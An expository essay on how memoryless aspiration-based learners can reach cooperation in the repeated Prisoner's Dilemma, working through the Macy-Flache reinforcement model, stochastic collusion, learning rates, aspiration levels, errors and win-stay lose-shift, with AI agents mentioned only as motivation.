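# Can memoryless learners cooperate? Aspiration-based updating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and AI agents with no shared history

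## The dilemma, the learner, and what "no history" can mean

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. It is the standard simple model of situations where cooperation would benefit everyone but is hard to achieve. Most explanations of how cooperation can still arise assume that players remember what a partner did, recognise that partner when they meet again, and reward or punish accordingly. Aspiration-based learning assumes much less. The learner repeats an action if the payoff meets its aspiration level and shifts away from the action if it doesn't. It has no model of its partner and may not even know that it has a partner. Two such learners can still end up cooperating under some conditions, and those conditions matter to anyone wondering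 how agents with no shared history, including AI agents, will treat each other.

### The game

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a plainer story about two people, Bill and Rose, who each like the colour of the other's cap better than their own. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 3, and if both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 4.

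Handing over the cap is cooperating and keeping it is defecting. The four payoffs have conventional letters: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. From here on the values are those of the caps, unless a study sets its own:

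| Payoff to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A player facing a cooperator gets 4 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is better by one point in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore get 1 point apiece when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

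In the same table, a player's own choice changes its payoff by one point, while its partner's choice changes it by three. This matters a great deal for a learner that sees only its own payoffs. A learner that hopes for a payoff of 2, for example, will be satisfied if its partner cooperates and disappointed if its partner defects, whatever it does itself.

Repetition can change the case for defecting, but it doesn't always. If both players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, backward induction is a well-known argument for defecting in all of them. Nothing the players do in round 100 can affect a later round, so both defect. Round 99 then can't affect round 100, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The argument assumes that each player is sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. In long games of fixed length, people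 mostly don't play this way until the last few rounds.

If instead the game continues after each round with some probability *p*, there is no last round to reason back from. Suppose two players both use GRIM, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. Sticking to it earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting now earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one third or more. The probability *p* is often called the shadow of the future, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions that people have used it to explain why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

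But a GRIM player must know whether its partner has ever defected and that this is the same partner, and it must weigh future payoffs to see that the strategy is worth following. Tit for Tat, which won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, requires less. A Tit for Tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it still needs to know that move.

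### A learner that settles for good enough

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimising. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two alternatives, so the search comes down to staying with the present action or leaning towards the other.

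The idea behind the leaning comes from Edward Thorndike, who experimented on animal learning at the end of the nineteenth century. Under his proposed "law of effect", responses followed by satisfaction become more likely when the same situation recurs, and responses followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. An aspiration level makes this computable by separating satisfying payoffs from disappointing ones.

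Take a learner with an aspiration level of 2:

- It cooperates and gets 3. It becomes more inclined to cooperate.
- It cooperates and gets 0. It becomes less inclined to cooperate.
- It defects and gets 4. It becomes more inclined to defect.
- It defects and gets 1. It becomes less inclined to defect, which with two actions means more inclined to cooperate.

The last case, mutual defection, is the outcome that game theory predicts, but it disappoints both players and so pushes them both away.

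In *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) contrast this "stimulus learning" with "belief learning", a distinction they take from the economist Reinhard Selten. A belief learner uses what others have done to predict what they will do next, then picks the best response. To do this, it must know its own payoff table, keep track of other players' choices, and solve a small maximisation problem. A stimulus learner does not need to know the payoff table or anything its opponent has done.

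The belief learner is better equipped than the satisficer but does no better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is the best response to every belief about the partner's next move, so a belief learner who forecasts that move perfectly will defect, and two of them will collect 1 each for as long as they play. A player who also forecast how its choice today would alter the partner's later choices could do better, but the belief learners in this literature consider only the next move. The satisficer checks only whether the payoff from the action it took was enough. Because it never compares the two rows of the table, it never discovers that defection is dominant, and so it can still cooperate.

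Learners may not usually find cooperation, even when it is open to them. In *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, Masuda and Nakamura (2010) observe that players using reinforcement learning, the wider family to which these rules belong, have generally been unsuccessful in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) cite theoretical papers in which mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome, and in certain settings the only one. These statements are compatible because the outcome depends heavily on how high the aspiration is, how fast the players learn, how often they choose an action by mistake, and how long one is prepared to wait.

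### What a memoryless learner keeps

"Memoryless" is a slightly misleading word for these learners, because past rounds do affect their behavior. In the model that Izquierdo and colleagues study, which the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache developed, each player has a probability of cooperating and adjusts it after every round. With payoffs, aspirations and learning speeds fixed, the two players' probabilities are the whole state of the game. This makes it a Markov process, meaning that the chances of what happens next depend on the present state and not on how the players reached it.

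Suppose a learner's tendency to cooperate is 0.8. It may have reached that value through a run of mutual cooperation, or through several rounds of mutual defection that made it less inclined to defect. Nobody can tell from the value alone which of these happened, and the learner can't report what happened last round or with whom. But its past experience is still the reason the value is 0.8 rather than 0.5.

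A memoryless learner here is an agent that keeps only a few numbers, which it updates as it plays (its tendency to cooperate and, in some models, a changing aspiration level). It keeps no record of past rounds or partners.

An agent that carries nothing forward is a different thing, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Imagine a player that starts every encounter at 0.5. It can be as disappointed as you like by the payoff it receives, but the adjustment disappears before it can affect anything, and the player will cooperate in its thousandth encounter exactly as often as in its first. Such an agent cannot learn between encounters. If it cooperates a lot, that is because somebody built or trained it to. (If an encounter lasts many rounds, the agent might still adjust within it and then start afresh with the next one. What it loses is whatever would have passed from one encounter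 to another.)

The model of Bendor and colleagues includes both kinds of agent, at opposite ends of a scale. In each round, with a small probability, a player "trembles": it discards the tendency it has learned and draws a new one at random. They suggest several interpretations, including that the player forgets, experiments, or dies and is replaced by a newcomer who knows nothing of the past. Their results concern trembles rare enough to leave plenty of time for learning in between. If the probability were one, every player would start every round with a fresh draw, and nothing it learned would carry over.

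### Three conditions that people run together

Saying that two agents have "no history" can mean three different things, and one can be true without the others. It can mean that the agents carry nothing over from earlier rounds, that they have never met and won't meet again, or that they have met, perhaps many times, but cannot tell.

A regular customer and a waiter in a neighbourhood restaurant satisfy all three conditions. Both carry something over from last week, they meet again, and they recognise each other. Most people have this setting in mind when they explain cooperation by repetition.

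Two agents can interact repeatedly without recognizing each other. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two parents, Alf and Beth, who each pack a snack for their child every morning. Alf chooses between raisins and cheese sticks, and Beth between popcorn and peanuts. Neither parent knows that the children share their snacks at school. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese, so each parent's choice decides whether the other parent has a sick child that evening. This continues day after day, and neither parent suspects that the other is involved. Alf and Beth are a fixed pair, meaning two agents who play each other in every round, whether or not they know it.

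"No history" can also mean that an agent carries a state from round to round but has no repeated partner. For example, a commuter in a large city decides every morning whether to let other cars merge. After a week of being cut off, the commuter may well be less generous on Monday to a driver who had nothing to do with it. Theorists usually model this as random matching, in which each agent draws a new partner from a population in every round. Remembering individual drivers would be of little use to the commuter, at least if the commuter hears nothing about their conduct before meeting them.

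Finally, the carried state can be missing. An office vending machine serves the same forty people every day and treats the hundredth coin exactly as it treated the first. Its customers, though, remember that it took their money on Tuesday and gave them nothing, so the conditions can hold for one side of a relationship and fail for the other.

Experiments have tested the case of Alf and Beth. In the 1950s the psychologist Joseph Sidowski and colleagues sat pairs of people in separate rooms, each unaware that the other existed. Each person had two buttons and an electrode on one hand. One button gave the other person points, and the second gave them a shock. Later experimenters dropped the shocks and kept the points. According to Colman and colleagues, a typical finding was that about 75% of choices were cooperative after 200 rounds, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping, and a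 few pairs settled into cooperating every time. Sidowski told some participants that they and another person controlled each other's points and shocks, but they cooperated no more often than those who weren't told. A later experiment found a small increase.

This is good evidence that a pair can drift towards cooperation without recognising each other, or even having any idea that they have a partner. It is weaker evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in Sidowski's game a player's choice has no effect on their own payoff. Relabelling the dilemma's payoffs of 4 and 3 as "good" and 1 and 0 as "bad" gives Sidowski's game, but it removes the extra point that tempts a player to defect.

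Recognition looks far more valuable in *Evolving cooperation* (1996), which simulated strategies evolving over generations and varied memory, partnership length and recognition separately. The strategies remembered between one and five past interactions, stayed with a partner for about one to a thousand rounds, and recognised individuals fully, not at all, or as far as selection favoured. A substantial, fixed amount of recognition kept mutual cooperation high even when pairs soon broke up. But these strategies respond to stored moves, which recognition lets them match to the right individual. An aspiration learner stores no moves, so the result doesn't directly carry over to it.

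Bendor and colleagues ask what stops two cooperating satisficers who keep meeting from learning that defection gives a higher payoff. If one of them defects, that player gets 4, is pleased, and becomes more likely to defect again. The partner gets 0, is disappointed, and also becomes more likely to defect. Before long both defect, both get 1, and the disappointment pushes both back towards cooperation. To an observer this resembles deliberate punishment, although neither player has noticed an offence or an offender. The defector ends up worse off because the partner's tendency has changed, which requires the partner to carry a state between rounds and the two to meet again. They argue that with random matching the defector has moved on by then and keeps the gain.

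If they are right, being in a fixed pair explains much of the cooperation that theorists usually attribute to memory and recognition. But their argument is about players who already cooperate, and it leaves open how two learners begin to cooperate and how much repetition is enough. Which of the three conditions does cooperation by aspiration need: carrying a state from round to round, meeting the same partner again, or recognising that partner?

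## The Macy and Flache model: how two learners reach cooperation

Shared disappointment can bring two aspiration learners back to cooperation after a lapse, but it's less obvious how they start cooperating, since neither is looking for cooperation or can propose it. In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), based largely on computer simulations, Macy and Flache proposed that two learners first cooperate by chance and are then satisfied enough to continue.

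The learning rule dates from 1955, when Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published it as a general model of how rewards and punishments change the probability of an action. According to Flache and Macy's *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange* (2006), Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied the rule to games in 1965, and Macy showed in a 1991 paper how two such learners could escape from mutual defection.

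### One round of learning

Each player cooperates with probability *p*. When the payoff arrives, the player turns it into a stimulus, *s*, by comparing it with its aspiration level, *A*:

*s* = (payoff − *A*) ÷ (largest gap between *A* and any of the four payoffs)

The stimulus is the payoff minus the aspiration level, divided by the largest possible gap between the two, which keeps it between −1 and 1. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2, the largest gap is 2, so the stimuli are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

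The player then adjusts *q*, the probability of the action it has just taken. The learning rate, *l*, is a number between 0 and 1.

- If *s* is positive, the new *q* is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *l* × *s*.
- If *s* is negative, the new *q* is *q* + *q* × *l* × *s*.

A satisfying payoff raises *q* by part of its distance from 1, and a disappointing one lowers *q* by part of its current value. The other action has probability 1 − *q*. A probability that starts between 0 and 1 can get arbitrarily close to either value but never reach it.

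Suppose both players start at 0.5 and have a learning rate of 0.5. One round can go four ways for a player:

| Own action | Partner's action | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

In the last row, for example, the player's probability of defecting was 0.5. The disappointment reduces it by a quarter, to 0.375, so the probability of cooperating rises to 0.625.

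If the two actions match, both players move to 0.625, and if they don't, both move to 0.25. A mismatch lowers both probabilities because the player who got 4 was rewarded for defecting and the player who got 0 was punished for cooperating. From any starting point, each player closes a fraction *l*/2 of the distance between *p* and 1 after matching actions, and loses a fraction *l* of *p* after mismatched ones. Two players who start with the same probability therefore always have the same probability. If they start with different ones, every round shrinks the difference, by at least a quarter when the learning rate is 0.5.

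This happens even though neither player knows anything about the other. Each player's payoff depends on what both did, which is enough to make their tendencies to cooperate rise and fall together. The players don't need to recognize each other, but the other two conditions are necessary. Each player must carry its probability of cooperating into the next round and meet the same partner there, because a stranger's probability would not have changed along with its own.

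The probabilities match exactly only because the payoffs are symmetrical around 2, with 3 and 1 each one point away and 4 and 0 each two points away. If the aspiration level were 1.5 and one player cooperated while the other defected, the cooperator's probability of cooperating would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and the defector's would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But the players' probabilities still move in the same direction after every outcome, as long as the aspiration level lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

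### The point that pulls the pair back

This pair does not drift steadily towards cooperation, even though mutual cooperation and mutual defection both make the players more likely to cooperate. We can see why by supposing that both players cooperate with probability *p* and calculating how much that probability changes on average.

Their actions match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and a match raises *p* by *l*(1 − *p*)/2. Their actions differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a mismatch lowers *p* by *lp*. The average change is therefore

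*l* × [(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) × (1 − *p*)/2 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *p*]

which simplifies to

(*l*/2) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*p* − 2*p*²).

The average change is zero when *p* is 1, because two players who are certain to cooperate keep cooperating. It is also zero when 1 − 2*p* − 2*p*² is zero, and the only probability for which that is true is (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. Below 0.366 the average change is upward, and between 0.366 and 1 it is downward. At 0.366, the players match in about 54% of rounds and mismatch in 46%, but each mismatch moves them a little further than each match, so the two effects cancel.

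Macy and Flache call a balance of this kind a self-correcting equilibrium. Flache and Macy (2002) defined it as a point where the expected change is zero and the players still face some chance of reward and some chance of punishment. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that this definition is too broad. In a related game called the Stag Hunt, a pair can satisfy it at 0.5 each, yet a slight push in the wrong direction moves them away from that point permanently. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore also require that small departures die out. The balance at 0.366 meets this stricter definition.

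At this point, the players both cooperate in only about 13% of rounds and both defect in about 40%. Each averages about 1.73 points a round, which is more than the 1 point that two belief learners would each get but less than the 2 points each player hopes for. The players are disappointed on average and keep changing their behavior, but they stay near this point because the changes they make after one disappointment tend to undo those they made after another.

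A stronger temptation to defect lowers the probability of cooperation at the self-correcting equilibrium. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 7 instead of 4 and the cooperator gets −3 instead of 0, while mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1. At an aspiration level of 2, the stimulus from a mismatch is then five times as strong as the stimulus from a match, rather than twice as strong. By the same calculation, the equilibrium probability of cooperation is 0.25.

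### Stochastic collusion

A pair can get away from 0.366 by luck, because its changes can differ from the average. For example, two players with a learning rate of 0.5 might each start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. They both defect, and their probabilities rise to 0.63. One then defects alone, and both probabilities fall to 0.31. Mutual defection raises them to 0.48, and another lone defection drops them to 0.24. Two more rounds of mutual defection bring them up to 0.57. The players then happen to cooperate together twice, which raises the probabilities to 0.68 and then 0.76. After four more rounds of joint cooperation, they are at 0.92.

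Macy called this "stochastic collusion". The players behave as if they had agreed to look after each other, but they have only made the same choices several times in a row. Much of the early progress toward cooperation comes from mutual defection, since two players who rarely cooperate match most often by both defecting. The later rounds have to be mostly joint cooperation.

When each player cooperates with probability 0.9, their actions match 82% of the time, and both probabilities then rise slightly to 0.925. The other 18% of the time, one player defects alone and both probabilities fall to 0.45. The most likely change is upward, but the average change is downward because the rare fall is much larger than the usual rise. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the probabilities must fall back.

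Cooperation can last indefinitely, because every round of joint cooperation makes the next defection less likely. If each player cooperates with probability 0.9, both cooperate with probability 0.81. If they do, the probability for the following round is 0.925², or about 0.86, then about 0.89, and so on towards 1. Multiplying all of these together gives the chance that neither player ever defects again, which is about 0.44, the figure Izquierdo and colleagues report. The product doesn't shrink to zero because the probabilities approach 1 quickly enough. The players' individual chances of defecting, added up along an unbroken run of cooperation, never total more than 0.8, however long the run lasts.

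Starting from 0.5 each, the same calculation gives less than 1%, so most pairs will not lock in at the first attempt. A pair that fails falls back but eventually has another lucky run. Because the number of attempts is unlimited and each has a real chance of success, the pair eventually locks in. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) proved this for Macy and Flache's model in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*. For the payoffs used here and an aspiration level of 2, the pair converges to certain mutual cooperation with probability 1.

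Earlier theorists had proved similar results for other aspiration learners by assuming inertia, a bias toward repeating the most recent action. Macy and Flache's players have no inertia, so those theorems don't apply to them.

Lock-in therefore means that the total chance of a pair defecting again, over all future rounds, is small. Defection remains possible even after a million rounds of cooperation, because the probability of cooperating can never reach 1 in a finite number of rounds. Macy and Flache's simulations, some of which had lock-in rates as high as 100%, therefore puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues at first. They note that a run that ended at exactly 1 must have departed from the rule, perhaps because the computer rounded a number.

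Flache and Macy compared the Bush-Mosteller rule with the Roth-Erev model, another well-known account of learning in games, and found that both predict stochastic collusion. The two models work quite differently, because in the Roth-Erev model learning slows down with experience and payoffs never actively drive a player away from an action. Stochastic collusion therefore doesn't seem to be specific to the Bush-Mosteller rule.

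The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma make cooperation harder to reach than in two milder dilemmas that use the same four numbers. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays the most, 4, and defecting against a cooperator pays 3. In Chicken, mutual defection pays the least, 0, and a lone cooperator gets 1. Flache and Macy ran each of the three games 1,000 times at a high learning rate and counted the pairs that had settled into cooperation within 250 rounds. Pairs did so most often in the Stag Hunt and least often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

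The arithmetic of a single round shows why. If both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5, one round of mutual cooperation raises that probability to 0.75 in the Stag Hunt, but only to 0.625 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One round of mutual defection raises it to 0.75 in Chicken, and again only to 0.625 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the two outcomes that move players toward cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they are also the two that players react to least strongly.

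### Fast and slow learners

The learning rate *l* is only a multiplier in the formula for the average change, so it does not affect where the self-correcting equilibrium lies. One might guess that slow learners do what fast learners do but take proportionally longer, so that a pair learning an eighth as fast would need about eight times as many rounds.

Izquierdo and colleagues tested this by replicating the model with 1,000 simulated pairs at each of two learning rates. The aspiration level was 2, and both players started with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. At a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all the pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At a learning rate of 1/16, the players' probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

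This is because the escape depends on luck, which slow learning averages out. A fast learner's probability depends mostly on the last few rounds, and it isn't unusual for a few rounds in a row to go well. A slow learner's probability depends on dozens of rounds, which nearly always include about the expected number of mismatches.

Players with a learning rate of 0.5 need seven matches in a row to climb from 0.366 to above 0.9. The chance of such a run starting at any given moment is about 1 in 28. Players with a learning rate of 1/16 need 59 matches in a row, which has a chance of about one in a trillion. A run can survive an occasional mismatch, so these aren't exact rates of escape, but the difference between them is enormous. Even if the slow learners started at 0.9, they would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of never defecting again, compared with 44% for the fast ones.

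The theorem and the simulation are consistent, because the slow pairs will also end up cooperating with probability 1 if they play for long enough. Izquierdo and colleagues borrow the term "ultralong run" for the period in which such a result describes behavior well. For slow learners, this period may begin after any realistic relationship has ended, and until then the self-correcting equilibrium is the better prediction.

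Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, explains why the average motion of Macy and Flache's players describes their behavior well for a limited time but not in the long run. The players always adjust by the same fraction, so a lucky run can still move them away from the average path after any amount of experience. For learners whose adjustments shrink at the right pace as they gain experience, the actual motion can come arbitrarily close to the average motion in the long run.

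Other work suggests that strong reactions help. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* compares Macy and Flache's stimulus with a steeper one, under which most payoffs make the player nearly certain of its next move. Players with the steeper stimulus cooperated much more. Their aspiration levels moved with experience, so the study doesn't directly test fixed aspirations, but the explanation is much the same. When players react weakly to the last round, cooperation can't build from one round to the next.

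Fast learning also helps a pair recover after cooperation collapses. In a sample run of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Flache and Macy present, the players defect often between rounds 20 and 60 but then return to cooperation. Flache and Macy add that a pair with a low learning rate has trouble recovering.

It is less clear whether people learn this way. Flache and Macy acknowledge that cooperation tends to decline during laboratory experiments, which fits poorly with a model in which pairs always recover. The study they cite for this had people contribute to a public good, so its results may not apply to pairs. Izquierdo and colleagues mention that many people learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But they also report Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's explanation that people learn which strategy to use, and not just which action to take. That strategy may be one like Tit for Tat, which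 a memoryless learner couldn't use because it requires remembering the partner's last move. If Erev and Roth are right, human cooperation in these experiments isn't evidence that aspiration alone is enough.

### How much to hope for

Everything so far has assumed that both players hope for 2 points. Other aspiration levels can change which outcomes lock in. An outcome locks in if it gives both players more than they hope for, since each then becomes more and more likely to repeat its part in it. Macy and Flache call such a state a self-reinforcing equilibrium. For the payoffs of the caps, and with the same aspiration level for both players, the possibilities are these:

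| Aspiration level | Outcomes that can lock in |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four, including one player exploiting the other |
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation only |
| Above 3 | None |

A player with very low hopes is satisfied with any payoff, so two such players can lock into whatever they happen to do first. If they hope for a payoff between 0 and 1, being exploited disappoints them but mutual defection doesn't. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs of players who hoped for 0.5, each with a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial 0.9 probability of cooperating. About 70% of the pairs ended up cooperating and the other 30% defecting.

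When aspirations are above 3, even mutual cooperation disappoints both players. A player who hopes for 3.5 is satisfied only when exploiting the other, and both players can't do that at once, so the pair never settles. In the long run, the share of time they spend in each state is fixed and doesn't depend on where they started.

When aspirations are in the middle range, from 1 to 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome the players can settle into, and the theorem guarantees that they will reach it. But the practical prospects for cooperation differ a lot within that range.

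Suppose both players aspire to a payoff of 2.9. Mutual defection pays far less than this, so they leave it quickly, but mutual cooperation pays barely enough to satisfy them. At a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation closes less than 2% of the gap between a player's probability of cooperating and 1. If both players start with a probability of 0.9, the chance of an unbroken run of cooperation is less than 1 in 100,000.

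Now suppose the players hope for a payoff of 1.1. Mutual cooperation pleases them greatly, and if each cooperates with probability 0.9, they have a better than even chance of never defecting again. But mutual defection hardly bothers them, so if both are almost certain to defect, it takes 25 rounds of mutual defection to raise their probability of cooperating to 0.35. Players who hope for 2 pass that point in two rounds.

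This is why Flache and Macy emphasise a balance between the punishment for defection and the reward for cooperation. The learners have to be dissatisfied enough with mutual defection to leave it and satisfied enough with mutual cooperation to stay, and both depend on the aspiration level. That level can also be too high, because two players who each accept only the best payoff can never both be satisfied.

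### When players slip

Because real agents make mistakes, Izquierdo and colleagues add trembles to the model. After choosing an action, each player takes the other one with a small probability *ε*. The player's tendency stays as it was until the payoff arrives, and the player then learns from the action it took, even if that action was a mistake. In the model of Bendor and colleagues, a tremble instead replaces the player's learned tendency with a new one.

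Permanent lock-in depends on the chance of defection falling towards zero as cooperation continues. With trembles, each player's chance of defecting can't fall below *ε*. If *ε* is one in a thousand, two players who both intend to cooperate will still see one of them defect about once every 500 rounds. Over endless play, the chances of a slip add up without limit, so every run of cooperation eventually ends.

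How much this matters depends on how quickly the players return to cooperation. At a learning rate of 0.5, one slip lowers two committed cooperators' probability of cooperating from nearly 1 to about 0.5. In a sample run with *ε* at one in a thousand, Izquierdo and colleagues found that such a pair quickly returned to cooperation, later slipped again, and returned again.

At a learning rate of 0.25, the slip does less damage and leaves the players at about 0.75. That is still above the self-correcting equilibrium, so on average the pair drifts down towards it. Once there, the pair needs 14 matches in a row to climb back above 0.9, and the chance of that at any given moment is about 1 in 850. Izquierdo and colleagues found that these slower pairs usually took many rounds to return. Among these learners, reacting slowly to a partner's mistake makes recovery take longer, even though a slow reaction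 is often thought of as a kind of forgiveness.

Trembles do help in one way, by making the share of time a pair spends in each state in the long run independent of where it began, as Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) proved. Without trembles, the first few rounds might settle the whole future of a pair that could lock into either cooperation or defection. With them, players who hope for 2 spend more time near mutual cooperation as error rates get smaller, wherever the pair began.

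The same fact works against players with low aspirations. Suppose both players in the pair with an aspiration of 0.5 are nearly certain to cooperate, and one defects by mistake. That player gets 4, far more than it hoped for, and its probability of cooperating drops to about 0.5. The partner gets 0, only slightly less than it hoped for, and its probability falls to about 0.93. The pair may recover, but the player who defected will now defect in about half of the following rounds and will usually be rewarded for it.

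Now suppose that both players are nearly certain to defect and one of them cooperates by mistake. That player gets 0 and becomes even less inclined to cooperate, while the partner gets 4 and becomes even more inclined to defect. Neither player learns that cooperating can be rewarded unless both make this mistake in the same round, which happens about once in a million rounds when *ε* is one in a thousand.

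A single tremble can therefore end mutual cooperation, while ending mutual defection takes two at once. Without trembles, 70% of these pairs ended up cooperating. When Izquierdo and colleagues added trembles, the pairs moved towards mutual defection. The simulations suggest that mutual defection is the only outcome that would survive if trembles became very rare but never stopped.

Izquierdo's thesis concludes from results like this one that an outcome's stability depends on how a deviation affects both players. The most stable outcomes tend to be those where a deviation hurts the deviator and leaves the other player unharmed. Mutual defection fits this description, because a player who abandons it loses a point while the partner gains three. Mutual cooperation is the reverse, because a player who abandons it gains a point while the partner loses three. Players who hope for 2 can still reach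 lasting cooperation because they find mutual defection unsatisfactory and so can't settle into it, however stable it would otherwise be.

Flache and Macy set the aspiration level at 2 because that is the average of the four payoffs, which is what a player would expect if both players acted at random. A learner that has never seen the payoff table can't calculate this average. Unless a designer happens to set a suitable level, the learner has to find one from the payoffs it receives, so its aspiration level will change while it is learning what to do.

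## Win-stay, lose-shift and aspirations that move

The effect of a moving aspiration level is easiest to see in players who react to every payoff as strongly as they can, because chance then has very little effect on their choices. These players follow win-stay, lose-shift, which means they repeat an action if its payoff was at least their aspiration level and switch otherwise. Two such players start cooperating almost at once if the aspiration level is fixed in the right range. When they have to find that range from their own payoffs, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly their aspirations adjust.

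### Total reactions

In Macy and Flache's rule, a player becomes certain to repeat an action when the learning rate multiplied by the stimulus is 1, and certain to drop it when the product is −1. Even with a learning rate of 1, payoffs of 3 and 1 don't produce certainty in a player whose aspiration is 2, because the stimuli are only 0.5 and −0.5. Win-stay, lose-shift is the limiting case in which the product is 1 after every satisfactory payoff and −1 after every disappointing one.

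Suppose the aspiration level is fixed somewhere between P and R, which for the caps means between 1 and 3. The player then does the following:

- After cooperating and getting 3, it cooperates again.
- After cooperating and getting 0, it defects.
- After defecting and getting 4, it defects again.
- After defecting and getting 1, it cooperates.

Win-stay, lose-shift, which game theorists often call Pavlov, cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. It doesn't need to see its partner's action, because the rule uses only its own action and payoff. Its tendency to cooperate is always 0 or 1.

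Two such players always make the same choice after the first round, because both respond to whether their previous actions matched. After a match, they both cooperate. After a mismatch, they both defect, which counts as a match, so they cooperate in the next round. They are therefore cooperating by the third round at the latest, without the lucky run that Macy and Flache's players need.

A fixed pair recovers from a mistake in the same way:

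| Round | First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 4 and 0 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |

Two Tit for Tat players do worse after the same mistake. Each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another mistake happens, and each averages 2 points a round.

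The table also shows that the first player would lose points by defecting on purpose. It gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, when steady cooperation would have given it 6. In general, such a defection loses points if T + P is less than 2R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which many studies use, T + P equals 2R and the defector breaks even.

If each player does the opposite of what it intends with probability *ε*, their actions differ only when exactly one of them slips. The chance of this is 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), so both intend to defect in that share of rounds and to cooperate in the rest. Allowing for the slips themselves, each player cooperates in about 97% of rounds if the error rate is 1%, and in about 76% if it is 10%.

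Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against a partner who always defects. The player cooperates and gets 0, so it switches to defection and gets 1. But 1 is also disappointing, so it goes back to cooperating. It alternates forever and averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector averages 2.5. The player would average 1 if it defected every time.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the case for the strategy in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They simulated populations of strategies, each defined by its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, and let successful strategies spread and mutate. Win-stay, lose-shift did better than Tit for Tat because it corrects mistakes and can exploit players who always cooperate. If it defects against such a player by accident, it gets a payoff of 4 and keeps defecting until one of them makes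 another mistake. If both players make mistakes at the same rate, it ends up defecting about half the time.

Although win-stay, lose-shift is known for cooperation, its ability to exploit unconditional cooperators is an advantage. If unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, their numbers can drift upwards, and constant defectors can then exploit them. Masuda and Nakamura repeat this argument in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, but they still consider win-stay, lose-shift too generous to unconditional cooperators.

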